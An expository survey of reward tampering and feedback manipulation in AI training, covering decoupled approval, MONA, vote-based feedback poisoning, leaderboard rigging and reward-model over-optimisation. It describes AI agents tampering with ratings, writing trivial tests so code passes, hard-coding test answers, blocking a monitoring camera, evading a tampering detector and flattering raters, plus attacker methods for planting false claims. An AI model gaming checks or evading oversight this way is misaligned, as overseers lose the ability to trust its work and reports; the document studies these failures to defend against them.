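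It is also unclear which default is right. One candidate, what the user would have wanted without the assistant, is close to the "natural shifts" standard that Carroll and colleagues examined. That standard gives an assistant no credit for helping someone develop.

### Approval-directed agents

Designers can avoid giving an agent a long-term goal instead of protecting the process by which it learns one. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which at each step take the action their supervisor would rate most highly. As in TAMER and COACH, the supervisor already considers long-term consequences when rating an action, so the agent only has to maximise the rating of its next action.

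This removes the reward for slowly changing the supervisor to get better ratings later, but it doesn't protect against an action that immediately distorts its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by drawing on Christiano's proposal, which lets the supervisor rate a different action from the one the agent takes.

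Suppose an office assistant can either do honest work or press a button that tampers with the scoring system. Its supervisor rates honest work 1 and pressing the button 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to whatever rating the system is recording at the time. If the supervisor always rates the action the assistant has just taken, honest work scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so the assistant learns to press it.

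In decoupled approval, the assistant draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor to rate the other. If it currently chooses each action half the time, these four cases are equally likely:

| Action taken | Action rated | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Press | 0 |
| Press | Work | 11 |
| Press | Press | 10 |

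Honest work now averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so the assistant learns to work. Pressing still inflates ratings, but on average it inflates them equally for both actions.

### Why the distortion cancels

Call the action taken $a$ and the action rated $k$. The supervisor's true rating is $\delta(s,k)$, and the distortion $c$ depends on what happened after $a$. The update is the same as COACH's basic update, except that it changes the probability of the rated action, not the one taken:

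$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average of the part involving $c$ splits into a product:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

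The last factor is zero, for the same reason that a uniform bonus cancels in COACH, so the average update is the same as it would be if nobody could tamper with the ratings. When $a$ and $k$ are the same action, the average doesn't factor this way, and the distortion remains in the update for the action that caused it.

The cancellation holds only on average. A single update can still reward pressing the button, as in the table's last row, and large distortions make the updates noisier. The agent may therefore need many ratings to learn the 1-point difference.

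### Tests of decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. Small apples were worth 1 point, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The simulation stored each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded rating ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

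| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

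Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval and one-step training. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't go looking for the blocks. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, the rate fell to that of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably disturbed them by accident. Each figure averages only two runs, but tampering rates for the approval methods differed by less than three points between runs, so the fall from 18% to 6% is unlikely to be chance.

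The penalty for detected tampering failed, even though the detector fired in 98% of episodes when tested on a tampering agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Williams and colleagues' filtered chatbot similarly switched to behaviour that the filter missed. Decoupled approval needs no detector, and the simulated supervisor in these tests didn't try to penalise tampering.

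However, the approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, not from a person. Training took about 100 million steps, far more than anyone could rate. The experiments show that the method can work when approval is accurate, but they don't show that people can provide accurate approval.

### Where decoupled approval breaks down

The proof assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, because some actions specifically raise their own ratings. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that pressing the button is good.

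Suppose pressing the button adds 10 to the recorded rating only when the supervisor is rating button-pressing. If the assistant presses it with probability $q$, the average recorded rating for pressing is $10q$, while the rating for honest work stays at 1. Training therefore favours work as long as the assistant presses less than 10% of the time, and favours pressing above that. Decoupling still helps if such actions are rare at the start, whereas ordinary approval training would favour pressing however rare it was, because pressing would be rated 10 and work 1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee of this kind is possible but leave the proof to later work.

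Chatbots pose a further problem because a person has to read a reply to rate it. A reply that flatters or misleads the reader therefore affects its own rating, even if the assistant never sends it to the user. A company could have someone other than the user rate the replies. That person is less likely to be swayed by flattery aimed at the user, but also knows less about what the user needs.

The method also assumes that the supervisor can foresee each action's consequences. Decoupling makes this harder because half or more of the ratings may be for actions nobody took, so the supervisor has to imagine what would have followed.

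### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to language models. They distinguish reward hacks that take one step, such as a flattering reply, from those that need several coordinated steps, such as disabling a camera and then stealing what it was monitoring. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is meant to prevent only the multi-step kind. They expect these hacks to become harder for people to recognise as systems grow more capable, because the individual steps can look harmless.

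A blog post about the work by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explains that a trained agent can get its foresight from two places. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it comes from the optimisation, which gives early actions credit for whatever reward follows, including reward for plans that nobody understands. In MONA, it comes from an overseer, who rewards an action for how useful it looks for the future. The agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

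$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a hack whose payoff comes later, unless the overseer approves of the preparation. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack. It is enough that they see no particular merit in the step that sets it up.

The overseer can ask the agent for its reasons, consult experts or spend weeks on research before approving an action, but the approval must not depend on the action's outcome. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues did base approval on outcomes, by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The trained model learned to steer the frozen copy, and multi-step hacking returned.

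### The test-writing experiment

In one of their experiments, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. This represents cases where people rely partly on an AI system to evaluate its own work. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and evaluated it on 500 others. The model was too good at these problems for training to improve it much, so they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

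For each problem, the model wrote ten tests. Another copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used exactly the same scores. The only difference was that in ordinary training, the score for the program also affected how the model learned to write tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get full marks for correctness, and the program passes 70% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Leaving out the length penalty, the model's rewards for writing each kind of test are:

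| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |
| MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The numbers are invented, but the model trained in the ordinary way did learn to write trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, all ten of its tests for a list-sorting problem used the same already sorted list. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The length penalty probably encouraged this, because leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. Later in training, the model settled on writing one test ten times and a program that always returned the same value.

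The MONA model sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, it scored lower than the other model on the tests the models wrote for themselves, but higher on separate, high-quality tests that neither had trained on. Choosing between them by training reward alone would therefore have selected the model that wrote worse code.

In this experiment, MONA only removed the reward for making tests trivial. It didn't reward thorough tests, as the equal scores in the example show. That was enough for a model that already tended to write reasonable tests, but approval that took coverage into account might have produced better ones. The task also had only two steps, and the model is now old.

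A simpler experiment with longer sequences used a grid world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can push in two boxes if it first uses one to block the camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while MONA agents pushed in one box as intended. Retraining with MONA also corrected an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick. The approval came from a program that was programmed with the intended behaviour. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task, which eventually brought the hacking back.

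### What MONA leaves unsolved

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues sometimes saw the model write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. They also say that MONA can't fix sycophancy in single replies. If a rater prefers a reply that agrees with them, one-step training still rewards agreement.

This limits how much MONA could help with today's chatbots, because much of their training already treats a whole reply as one step. Meta's policy learned to say "bye" from rewards for individual replies, which MONA would not have changed. MONA might have helped more in Williams and colleagues' advice setting, where persuading users to try something risky made them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. It would not have rewarded the persuasive reply for those later ratings, though users might still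 have liked the reply itself.

Step size involves a similar compromise, because an overseer can hardly tell what a single click is for, while a step as long as a day's work leaves room for an elaborate hack. In the discussion under the blog post, one of the authors suggests steps of perhaps 100 clicks for a computer-using agent, and would let the overseer see each step's immediate result. A reader had objected that such an agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. The author replied that an overseer might wrongly approve of opening a restaurant's menu page when the task is to book a table, but could then approve of going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless.

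MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't carry out a multi-step hack. Each step of a harmful plan might happen to look good to the overseer. An agent might also have picked up long-term goals during training and pursue them even though nothing rewards it for doing so. Richard Ngo raised this worry about short-sighted training in 2020.

An agent trained with MONA may miss good plans that people don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. The agent can still become better than its overseer, because judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as an expert if approval accurately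 reflects how well the expert would do after each action, though real approval is less accurate than that.

### Evidence from 2026

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, investigated what happens when the approval has to be learned. In the original researchers' released data, an agent trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and scored twice 91.5% of the time, and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With perfect approval, MONA's rates were 0% and 99.9%. Heath didn't repeat the training, so these figures aren't an independent replication.

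Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to hacking. The reward was the difference between their predictions. The best agent never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The classifiers also needed examples labelled as hacking, but MONA is most useful when people can't recognise hacking.

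Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still notice and fix most reward hacks before they did serious harm, so MONA wasn't worth the loss of capability. That reasoning has become weaker. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating, then to coordinated autonomous cyberattacks. It finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often, but reports that their hacks are more sophisticated. This strengthens the case for testing MONA on current models, although it doesn't show that MONA would have prevented these hacks.

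### What each method asks of people

All three methods depend on people doing something that users of a live product rarely do.

| Method | What people have to provide | Influence that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual reward learning | A precise definition, in advance, of whose answer counts and in what circumstances they would have given it | Any that the definition fails to exclude |
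| Decoupled approval | Ratings of actions that the system may not have taken | Actions that specifically raise their own ratings |
| MONA | A judgment of how useful each step will be, without waiting to see how things turn out | Anything that wins approval within one step |

Counterfactual learning is the hardest of these methods to design and the furthest from practical use, but it offers the broadest protection if designers define the counterfactual correctly. Decoupled approval suits paid raters, who can judge proposals from a queue. Users mostly react to what the system did, so a heart or a kept edit can't serve as a decoupled rating. MONA is the easiest to add to existing training, and a quick rating of a single reply already meets its requirement that feedback not wait for outcomes. But a user who taps thumbs-up after a few seconds has hardly considered the reply's long-term usefulness,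 which the approval is supposed to measure.

MONA's rule also conflicts with asking users for feedback again once they know the outcome, which is a remedy for failures they can't see. Liang and colleagues similarly proposed in 2025 to reduce sycophancy by showing raters a simulation of what a reply would lead to. Farquhar and colleagues reply that rewarding outcomes would again allow multi-step hacks, and would rather improve people's judgment of single steps. Which danger matters more depends on the product. Hidden mistakes and flattery are probably the greater problem for a chatbot that answers isolated questions, and later feedback would help. Rewarding outcomes is riskier when an agent works for days and can affect how people measure its results.

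## Users who manipulate the feedback

Counterfactual learning, decoupled approval and MONA are meant to stop a system from gaining by influencing the people who rate it. People can also use their ratings to influence the system. Some are attackers who want to change what everyone gets, for example by making a chatbot repeat a false claim. Others are ordinary users who know that a product learns from their behaviour, so they change how they behave to get the results they want. They might skip a video they'd enjoy because they don't want to be shown more like it. Both groups make the feedback misleading, but a company has good reason to block the attackers and little reason to block the ordinary users.

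### Planting false claims through votes

An attacker with an ordinary account can choose what to ask a chatbot and how to vote on its replies, but can't write the replies or edit the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this limited access is enough to plant false information. Their simulated attacker gets the model to sometimes give a false answer and upvotes it when it appears. Training on the votes makes that answer more likely, including for other people who ask about the same subject. This is known as feedback poisoning.

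The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO on 2,000 rated examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The attacker promoted a made-up animal called a wag, false financial news, or code that skips a standard security check. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

| What the attacker promoted | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
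| Made-up animal | 5% → 51% or 65%, depending on the attack | Almost no effect |
| False financial news | 34% → 81% | Almost no effect |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

A model that guessed between two answers would be right half the time, so 51% shows only that the model had stopped rejecting the wag. When it answered freely, its answers reverted to its earlier knowledge. Even 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000 produced false answers only 16% of the time. The insecure code is more worrying because the model wrote it itself. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

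The limited access partly protected the model. When the researchers wrote the false replies directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93% of its free answers.

In these tests, the number of planted votes mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 planted examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the planted votes all pushing in the same direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other things. If nobody else asks about wags, a million votes on recipes don't contradict the attacker. It would probably be harder to change an answer that thousands of people rate every day.

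These results come from small models and simulated votes, and commercial products may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. The effect was also much smaller with DPO, a training method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, at about 11% when the model chose between answers and 5% when it answered freely.

### Vote manipulation in chatbot rankings

The website Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to visitors' choices, and hides the models' names until they have voted. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple classifier could tell with over 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written a reply, so a dishonest voter could still favour that model.

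In a simulation, it took 696 dishonest votes to move one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first. But the attacker would have needed to submit about 45,000 prompts, because Chatbot Arena picks models at random and most pairs don't include the target model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient approach. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two models can also affect the ranking of a third. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank.

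Both teams warned the site's operators in 2024. The site already had bot detection, limits on how quickly people could vote and checks for malicious users, and the operators began adding a login and more bot tests. They said at the time that they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking, but this is only weak reassurance because carefully disguised votes are hard to spot. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that its researchers got 100 automated queries past the site's bot checks in October 2024.

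An older and more famous case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within a day Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. PCWorld reported that Microsoft didn't explain how the attack worked, but that many people believed users had asked Tay to repeat phrases, which it then learned. A chatbot can repeat a phrase without learning anything, so the offensive messages don't prove that feedback had changed the model.

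### People who hide what they like

Ordinary users have a different reason to give misleading feedback. In most recommender systems, clicking on a video both plays it and counts as a request for more like it. Someone who wants to watch the video but doesn't want more like it has to either skip it or accept similar recommendations. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls users naive if they do what they enjoy most at the moment, and strategic if they also consider how their behaviour will affect later recommendations.

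In an example based on theirs, a site has ten horror films and ten comedies. The site assumes that every viewer likes only horror, only comedy, or both, so a single click on a comedy rules out "only horror". One viewer enjoys eight of the horror films and two of the comedies.

| | Clicks on every film they enjoy | Ignores the comedies |
|---|---|---|
| What the site concludes | Likes both | Likes only horror |
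| What it recommends | Half horror, half comedy | Horror |
| Share of recommendations the viewer enjoys | 50% | 80% |

The viewer benefits from hiding their interest in comedy, and the site benefits too because it gets more clicks. But the site's records now show that this person never watches comedies, when they actually enjoy one in five.

The error matters when the site changes. Suppose it considers a new version that recommends only its best-reviewed comedies, which are the two this viewer enjoys. From its records, the site would predict that the viewer will click on nothing. But the viewer would no longer have a reason to hide their taste, so their click rate would rise from 80% to 100%. Cen and colleagues prove that predictions can get the direction of a change wrong in this way. They also show that predictions can be badly wrong even if the site can model almost any pattern of behaviour,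 because people will behave differently under the new system.

Switching to a signal that people don't know about, such as how long they pause on a post, may work for a while. Once they find out, they can adjust that behaviour too, and they may trust the company less.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows why manipulating the feedback can be worse for people with unusual tastes. In their model, a minority and a majority both like mainstream videos, and each also has its own favourites. Minority users who watch mainstream videos risk being mistaken for members of the majority, so they avoid these videos despite enjoying them. The system then gets an exaggerated picture of what the minority likes. Under certain conditions, each minority user would be at least as well off if the others in the group had behaved naturally.

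### Evidence that people do this

Nearly 60% of the people in Haupt and colleagues' online survey said they deliberately shaped their TikTok feeds. Some watched videos they didn't care for because those videos were in the "right" category, and others hid real interests such as hiking. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), however, predicted that strategic behaviour by users would be fairly limited and often cooperative, as when people try to help a favourite creator.

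Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they had built. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people who listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, some people read that the system would pay more attention to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. The player actually chose songs at random for every group. People in the first group rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the second.

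Some participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But people who read about listening time also rated about three fewer songs than people who received no information, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. In a separate comparison, people who expected personal recommendations at the end rated 3.6 more songs, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds, than people who thought the study was about the public's general taste. So people apparently changed their behaviour partly to influence the recommendations they would get.

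The evidence that people withhold likes from songs they enjoy comes from a survey after the experiment; the experiment itself doesn't show this directly. One participant wrote, "I may like a song but not thumbs-up the song", to avoid a feed full of similar artists. Another gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. About 47% of the answers described clear attempts to influence real platforms, but this figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers ten times and the share varied a lot between attempts (a standard deviation of 19 percentage points).

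These studies are about music and short videos. People may behave differently with a chatbot, where it is less obvious how a rating will affect later replies.

### Defences and what they cost

**Limits on each account.** If a company counts at most five votes per account, an attacker who needs 200 votes needs 40 accounts. Limits work best against attacks that require a lot of activity. Min and colleagues say that daily voting limits could stop the simpler form of ranking manipulation, which can take more than 10,000 interactions to gain one place. Attacks that need only hundreds of votes are harder to stop. Limits also discard honest feedback from the heaviest users, who may know the product best. Requiring a login makes extra accounts harder to create, but it puts off people who want to stay anonymous. Limits on single accounts also don't stop a large group of real people who agree to vote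 the same way.

Extreme ratings can strongly affect an ordinary average, but robust averaging limits their influence. Suppose 90 people rate a reply 7 out of 10 and 10 attackers rate it 1. The mean falls to 6.4, but the median (the middle rating) stays at 7. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest tenth of the ratings before averaging, also gives 7.

The ten low ratings could instead come from blind users, because the reply relies on a chart that their screen readers can't describe. These ratings would be the same as the attackers', so they would have just as little effect on the median and the trimmed mean. Any method that uses only the ratings has this problem. The company could average the ratings of screen-reader users separately, but smaller groups are easier to take over. Ten attackers would make up a tenth of 100 raters, but half of a group with ten genuine members. Robust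 averaging also doesn't help with a subject like the wag, where the attacker may have cast all the votes.

**Comparison with trusted raters.** A company can have experts judge a sample of the replies that users have rated, and give less weight to accounts that often disagree with them. This suits questions with checkable answers, such as whether an animal exists or whether code is secure. It is less suitable for judging taste or usefulness, because the experts don't know what each user wanted. Annotators were poor at guessing users' ratings of the assistant for manual tasks, so this check could penalise many sincere users. An attacker can also build up a good record by voting honestly most of the time. Someone who casts 2,000 honest votes and 200 dishonest ones could still agree with the experts 91% of the time.

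Waiting a few weeks before learning from feedback gives a company time to notice and remove a sudden burst of similar votes. But by then the feedback describes an older version of the system, and the reward models for Meta's character chatbot went out of date within a month. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry also say that delay is unlikely to stop ordinary users from being strategic, because people think about how a platform will use their data but don't care much about when.

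A sincere minority is most at risk of having its feedback filtered out when its members act together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies users who cooperate to make a recommender show content it would otherwise suppress. A filter that detects coordinated behaviour could remove their feedback along with attackers' feedback. Before discarding an unusual cluster of votes, a company could read the replies and ask some of the voters what was wrong. This is slow and costs money, but it uses information that the votes don't contain.

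For ordinary strategic users, a better approach is to remove their reason to hide their preferences. Haupt and colleagues suggest an automatic incognito mode, in which the system tells people that certain videos won't affect their recommendations. The company gives up some data, but people can watch what they like. Haupt and colleagues also propose giving minority tastes extra weight, though some people in the majority will then get recommendations meant for someone else. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry suggest offering a choice of algorithms and ways for users to give direct feedback. A button for "I liked this, but don't show me more" would let users distinguish enjoying something from wanting more of it, which a click doesn't. Attackers could press it too, so its data would still need the other checks.

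## Limiting and checking how hard a feedback signal is optimised

Even sincere ratings contain errors. People tap thumbs-up because they are in a good mood, or thumbs-down because a correct answer disappointed them. Training favours replies with high ratings, including some that are rated highly mostly because of these errors, and the problem grows as a company optimises harder for ratings.

### Why a good proxy fails under pressure

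Suppose a reply's rating is its true value plus a random error. The value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a system writes 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest rating, that reply's rating averages about 3.5, but its true value averages only about 1.8.

Half of the 3.5 is error because value and error vary equally. In general, if $V$ is the value and $X$ the error, a reply with rating $s$ has an expected value of

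$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

As the system writes more replies to choose from, the rating overstates the quality of the chosen reply by more, but that reply still gets better. This kind of error therefore can't explain why heavy optimisation sometimes makes a system worse.

Rare, extreme errors in a feedback signal can mislead a system that optimises it hard. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains something that adds between 100 and 1,000 points to its rating without making it more valuable. Whenever the system writes such a reply, that reply outscores the ordinary ones, even if they are better.

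| Replies to choose from | Winner's rating, ordinary errors only | Winner's value, ordinary errors only | Winner's value, with rare extreme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 10,000 replies, the winning reply is almost certainly the one with the largest error, and it is no better than one chosen at random.

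*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the KL penalty prevents this. Suppose the starting model gives a certain reply once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 10,000 points too high. If training makes the reply 1,000 times as common, the average reward rises by about 10 points. But because 999 replies in 1,000 are the same as before, the KL divergence rises by only about 0.006 and users are hardly any better off.

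Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme score falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If error causes the heavy tail, some of these policies are no more useful than the starting model. The proof doesn't show that training would find them. If value and error are instead independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps making the model more useful.

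Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but both models are small and old, and real errors are probably not independent of value. Capping the reward also rules out this failure, but not milder ones, since a policy can reach the cap by saying goodbye in every message.

### Measured over-optimisation

Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

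The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Choosing the best of $n$ replies gives the largest gain at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 when choosing from about 150 replies and fall to about 0.66 when choosing from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, then successfully tested it on up to 60,000.

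Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

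Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built from Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. In their theoretical model, the gain over the starting model can't exceed

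$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows, $\sigma$ is the spread of true values and $p$ reflects how much comparisons on one prompt reveal about another. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't help and may hurt. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by only about 2.3.

In the experiments, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$, which grows by only about 25% as $M$ rises from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Switching a third of the labels to imitate human noise didn't change the pattern.

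This is discouraging for a company that hopes to solve the problem by collecting more hearts. But Aouad and colleagues gathered all their comparisons from the starting model, whereas users giving live feedback respond to the policy as it changes. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining reward models on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less than the one before. It also reports that reward models which reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but often lose that advantage or do worse once a policy trains against them. So a reward model's accuracy on stored comparisons is a poor guide to how much optimisation it can withstand.

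The errors can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed.

### Penalties, weights and constraints

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Either way, a company has to know when to stop, and it can't tell from the proxy score whether the gold score has already peaked.

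Another way to limit the pressure is to make user reactions one part of the reward, as Meta did with hearts. A weighted sum allows trade-offs, however. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on approval, a reply can lose 3 points of helpfulness and still come out ahead if it gains more than 7 points of approval. A constraint sets a floor instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{approval}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{helpful}}] \ge c$$

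Training can enforce this floor by raising the weight on helpfulness whenever the average drops below $c$. A floor of 1.45 would have allowed Meta's moderate variant, which scored 1.46, and excluded the aggressive one, which scored 1.28, regardless of how many hearts it earned. A rule against any increase in safety violations would have excluded both.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists constrained optimisation among the existing remedies for over-optimisation, along with ensembles, which combine several reward models. A constraint depends on an accurate measure, and if a reward model supplies the helpfulness score, the policy can exploit that model too. Ensembles are also limited, because models trained on the same reactions tend to share the same errors. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title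 gives a fair summary: ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A company can also decline to learn from reactions it can't interpret. For example, Kongsilp's stricter classifier ignored thanks for effort. Given equal numbers of plain acceptances and polite complaints, under 2% of the attempts it accepted would be failures, compared with about 18% for the earlier classifier. But the stricter classifier leaves fewer reactions to learn from, and most of those come from people who speak plainly.

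Ignoring examples can also create a loophole. Cursor's assistant learned to make invalid tool calls because the company discarded examples that contained them. Ignoring unclear reactions is therefore safest when the policy can't benefit from causing them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a more cautious, standard technique that evaluates a policy using the least favourable reward model still plausible given the data. This would treat an ambiguous "thanks anyway" as a complaint, which would sometimes penalise a good reply.

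### Measures kept out of training

A company can't detect errors in the training reward from the reward itself, so it needs another measure that training doesn't use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks on whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The measure needs to have different errors from the reward, which wasn't the case for OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update.

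A company can also make a measure less reliable by using it to choose between models. If it trains 100 versions and releases the one with the highest test score, the best-of-100 calculation applies to whole models. It can avoid this by keeping one test unused until it has chosen a final candidate.

A release gate uses a feedback signal as a minimum standard that a new version must meet. This applies less optimisation pressure than using the signal as a reward, because a version gains nothing by exceeding the threshold. Han and colleagues recommend using their heart-prediction model as a gate, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. They say it would mostly measure positive tone if used alone.

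A pass/fail test becomes less reliable when developers can retry it. Suppose a bad version of a model has a 5% chance of passing by luck each time. If developers submit it ten times, with small changes between attempts, the chance that it passes at least once is about 40%. Developers who adjust the model until it passes are also optimising for the test, though more slowly than an algorithm would.

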